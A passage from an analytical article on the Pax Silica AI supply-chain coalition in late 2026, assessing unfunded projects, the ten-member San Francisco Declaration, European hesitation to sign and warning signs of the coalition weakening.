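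Bean proposes a better incentive. If members want a Canadian or Australian plant to produce gallium, a metal used in some chips, the US Department of Defense could sign a 20-year agreement to buy the output. The plant would earn money only if it delivered the gallium, and the next administration would find it hard to abandon the long contract quietly. The contract would also address Bean's complaint that such investments take five to ten years, longer than the current administration will last.

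### What money has reached the projects

On 26 March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, factories and chip infrastructure, and said it would work with Congress on the money. The proposed co-investors are SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of the UAE. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) searched the records and could not establish that Congress had appropriated any of the $250 million or that the department had spent any. A Senate committee has asked the department for a strategy covering Pax Silica, but the request appears in explanatory material and is not yet a legal requirement.

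The cargo project is further along on paper. In June, Helberg announced a $50 million commitment for a system that would verify shipments cryptographically, use AI to rate their risk, and speed qualifying goods through Panama. The department invited applications on 12 August and closed them eight days later. The public listing allows up to three awards of at most $50 million each but gives the programme's estimated total funding as $0. The $0 figure may be a clerical matter and does not show that the money is missing. Bureaucracy Times could not confirm an award or the start of any work by 17 November.

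The Philippine zone would be the first Pax Silica site anywhere. Manila signed the Declaration in April. By mid-November it had not signed the framework agreement for the zone, though its Board of Investments still expected to do so before the end of the year. On 20 November the Philippine ambassador in Washington, Jose Manuel Romualdez, said the project would need a law, with hearings and debate in Congress. The Daily Tribune's *Pax Silica hub to go through Congress* (2026) also reports his assurances that the zone would have no data centres and that officials were dealing with the concerns of indigenous people. Hearings will take time, but they may well produce a zone that lasts longer, because the opponents will have had their say.

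| Project | Evidence by early December 2026 | Score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million fund | Announced intention, no appropriation found | 0 |
| Panama cargo system | Applications closed, no award confirmed | 0, or 1 if there is an unpublished award |
| Philippine zone | No framework agreement or law found | 0 |

A score of 1 requires a budget or rule that a government has adopted. The zeros are fair after one year, though harsh for the zone, because an industrial estate takes more than eight months to build. They are easier to justify for the fund and the Panama award, which mainly need decisions in Washington.

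Some smaller projects have started or are close to starting. The State Department planned a memorandum with Stanford University for a "Foundry School" to train engineers and manufacturers, and the United States and Kazakhstan have announced a joint zone for minerals. After the June summit, Bean still found "few tangible outcomes" and suggested having some by the first anniversary, such as investment announcements, agreements to buy minerals, groundbreaking at a site, or a line in the US budget. A week before that anniversary, none of the three large projects appears to have reached any of these milestones.

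All three depend mainly on American promises or on a host country's response to one. Nobody can score the contributions of Japan, Greece or Chile, because none of them has said in a Pax Silica text what it would do.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten members signed a second text at what the State Department called a Founders Retreat. Tulsa Today published the full text with the department's introduction. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom, which were the first ten states to join Pax Silica.

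The text defines two things that the ten want to protect. "Sensitive technologies" include goods, software, materials and knowledge that would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. "Critical infrastructure" covers ports, transport, communications and energy networks, and the digital platforms that manage them, if their disruption or hostile control would cause significant harm.

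Officials could not use these definitions to license exports. For example, whether an H200 chip bound for China is a sensitive technology depends on whether the buyer is hostile and the advantage is meaningful, and each of the ten governments judges both for itself. The EU's control list gives a performance score and a density figure, so an official can decide from a data sheet. The definitions do clearly cover the "means of production" for AI hardware, which include ASML's machines.

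Compared with the founding text, one commitment is firmer. The signatories are "resolved to establish working groups", which is the first joint task in either declaration. They do not give the number of groups, their subjects, or a date for them to meet. The list of five comes from the State Department's introduction, which calls them proposed:

- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in key sectors
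- supply-chain cooperation
- "safe harbors" and secure industrial hubs
- security and resilience.

The language on access has become weaker, while the members' understanding of what to guard has become more detailed. Access was the part of the bargain that India and the UAE cared about most. In 2025 the signatories said they would endeavour to provide it. In San Francisco they used an introductory clause to recognise the importance of promoting "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies". The 2025 wording still stands for everyone who signed it.

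Key4biz's *Prende vita la "dichiarazione di San Francisco" sulla corsa all'AI* adds that the declaration provides no funds, starts no new plants and does not divide production among the signatories. The declaration also refers throughout to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and a footnote explains that for some participants the phrase means artificial intelligence. This is a sensible compromise, though it suggests that not all ten were comfortable with the American term.

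### The missing European signatures

The Commission had not signed when the ten did. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) had reported the difficulty three days earlier. According to Key4biz, the Commission objected to the vague definitions, the reference to superintelligence, and the possible effect on the EU's freedom to make its own rules. The newspaper La Repubblica still expected the EU, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands to sign within days.

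None of the four appears to have announced a signature by 5 December, and Bureaucracy Times still counted ten signatories on 3 December. The published reservations are the Commission's. The three governments' own reasons are less clear, although the Dutch have an obvious one in ASML.

Key4biz argues that if governments accept a broad definition now and write the operating rules later, Europe could end up coordinating restrictions without a matching guarantee of technology or investment. A government that expects to bear much of the cost of a control has good reason to ask which products the control covers before agreeing to it.

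In early December the leaders of Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands joined President Macron and others in Paris to sign a pledge backing a plan by eight companies, including ASML and the French AI firm Mistral, to speed up AI development in Europe. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said at the event that both the United States and China had restricted access to the most advanced technology over the past year, according to CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos*. The Paris pledge does not prevent anyone from signing in Washington, but it does show that these governments now think American supply might stop.

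### A willing core, or ten early arrivals

On a hopeful reading, a willing core has begun to cooperate more closely while wider membership stays open. The San Francisco text partly supports this, since a smaller group has accepted a joint task that 25 had not. Erez Askal, who heads Israel's National AI Directorate, described it as a move from a shared vision to practical steps, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*. The group includes Japan, which makes chip equipment that others would struggle to replace, and the Gulf states, which have money.

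But the ten may be a core only because they joined early. They are exactly the first ten members to join, which would be a coincidence if the most committed members had selected themselves. More likely, Washington began with the founders and then asked some of the Europeans, who hesitated. The ten also cannot agree on a complete policy for lithography machines without the Netherlands.

The pessimistic reading, that the other 15 members have only signed, is roughly true of Greece or Finland, as far as public records show. It is less true of Panama, Kazakhstan and the Philippines, which are the planned sites of the most concrete projects. The Atlantic Council had warned that members depended on outsiders for minerals, and the admission of Chile, Argentina and Kazakhstan partly addresses that.

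Bean's hub-and-spoke description fits the evidence better than either reading. Washington makes a separate arrangement with each partner under a common name, and the partners have agreed to very little with one another. This structure can still produce useful mines and factories, but its cohesion is hard to measure because so far the members have mostly held meetings and signed documents. It is too early to call this dilution for the same reason, and because the founding text had little content to lose.

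The main danger of relying on a hub is that everything stops if the hub does, as happened with the Clean Network, another State Department campaign built around one official. Pax Silica has more to show than that campaign did, with proposed projects, outside investors and a Senate committee that has at least asked for a strategy. A project between two members without the United States, such as a Japanese-funded mineral plant in India, would be the best sign that the coalition could outlast Helberg.

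### The warning signs, one by one

| Sign | Verdict in December 2026 | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings continue but decide less | Absent. The latest meeting produced the first joint task | No working group has met by the middle of 2027 |
| A member postpones and cites another's inaction | Not visible, since members have no deadlines to miss | One European government says that it is waiting for another before signing |
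| A member adopts the rule and cancels its effect | Partly present in the United States, which sold H200 chips to China and restricted partners' access to AI models | Washington promises members notice before it restricts their access, and keeps to it |
| The average holds up while the hardest promise goes undone | Present. Signatures rose from 7 to 25 while the three large projects stayed unfunded or unsigned | Congress appropriates money for the fund, or Panama's system starts checking cargo |
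| Members send junior delegates or none | Unclear. Fifteen members did not sign in San Francisco, but some may not have had an invitation | The EU, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands sign, and send officials who can commit them |
| Reports come only from volunteers | Worse than the sign describes, because members have no common report at all | Each member publishes one act, with a date, and reports on it a year later |

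The fourth sign is the most serious, and two dates will test it soon. If the anniversary on 12 December passes without an award, an appropriation or a purchase agreement, that will be a missed opportunity, but Bean chose the date and no member ever accepted it. By contrast, the Philippines' own Board of Investments set the end of 2026 as the target for the Philippine framework agreement. One delay into 2027 could simply mean that the Philippine Congress is doing its work. If the government then misses a second date while Washington has still only announced its fund, other candidates will have good reason to prefer the bilateral deals that Indonesia and Malaysia chose.
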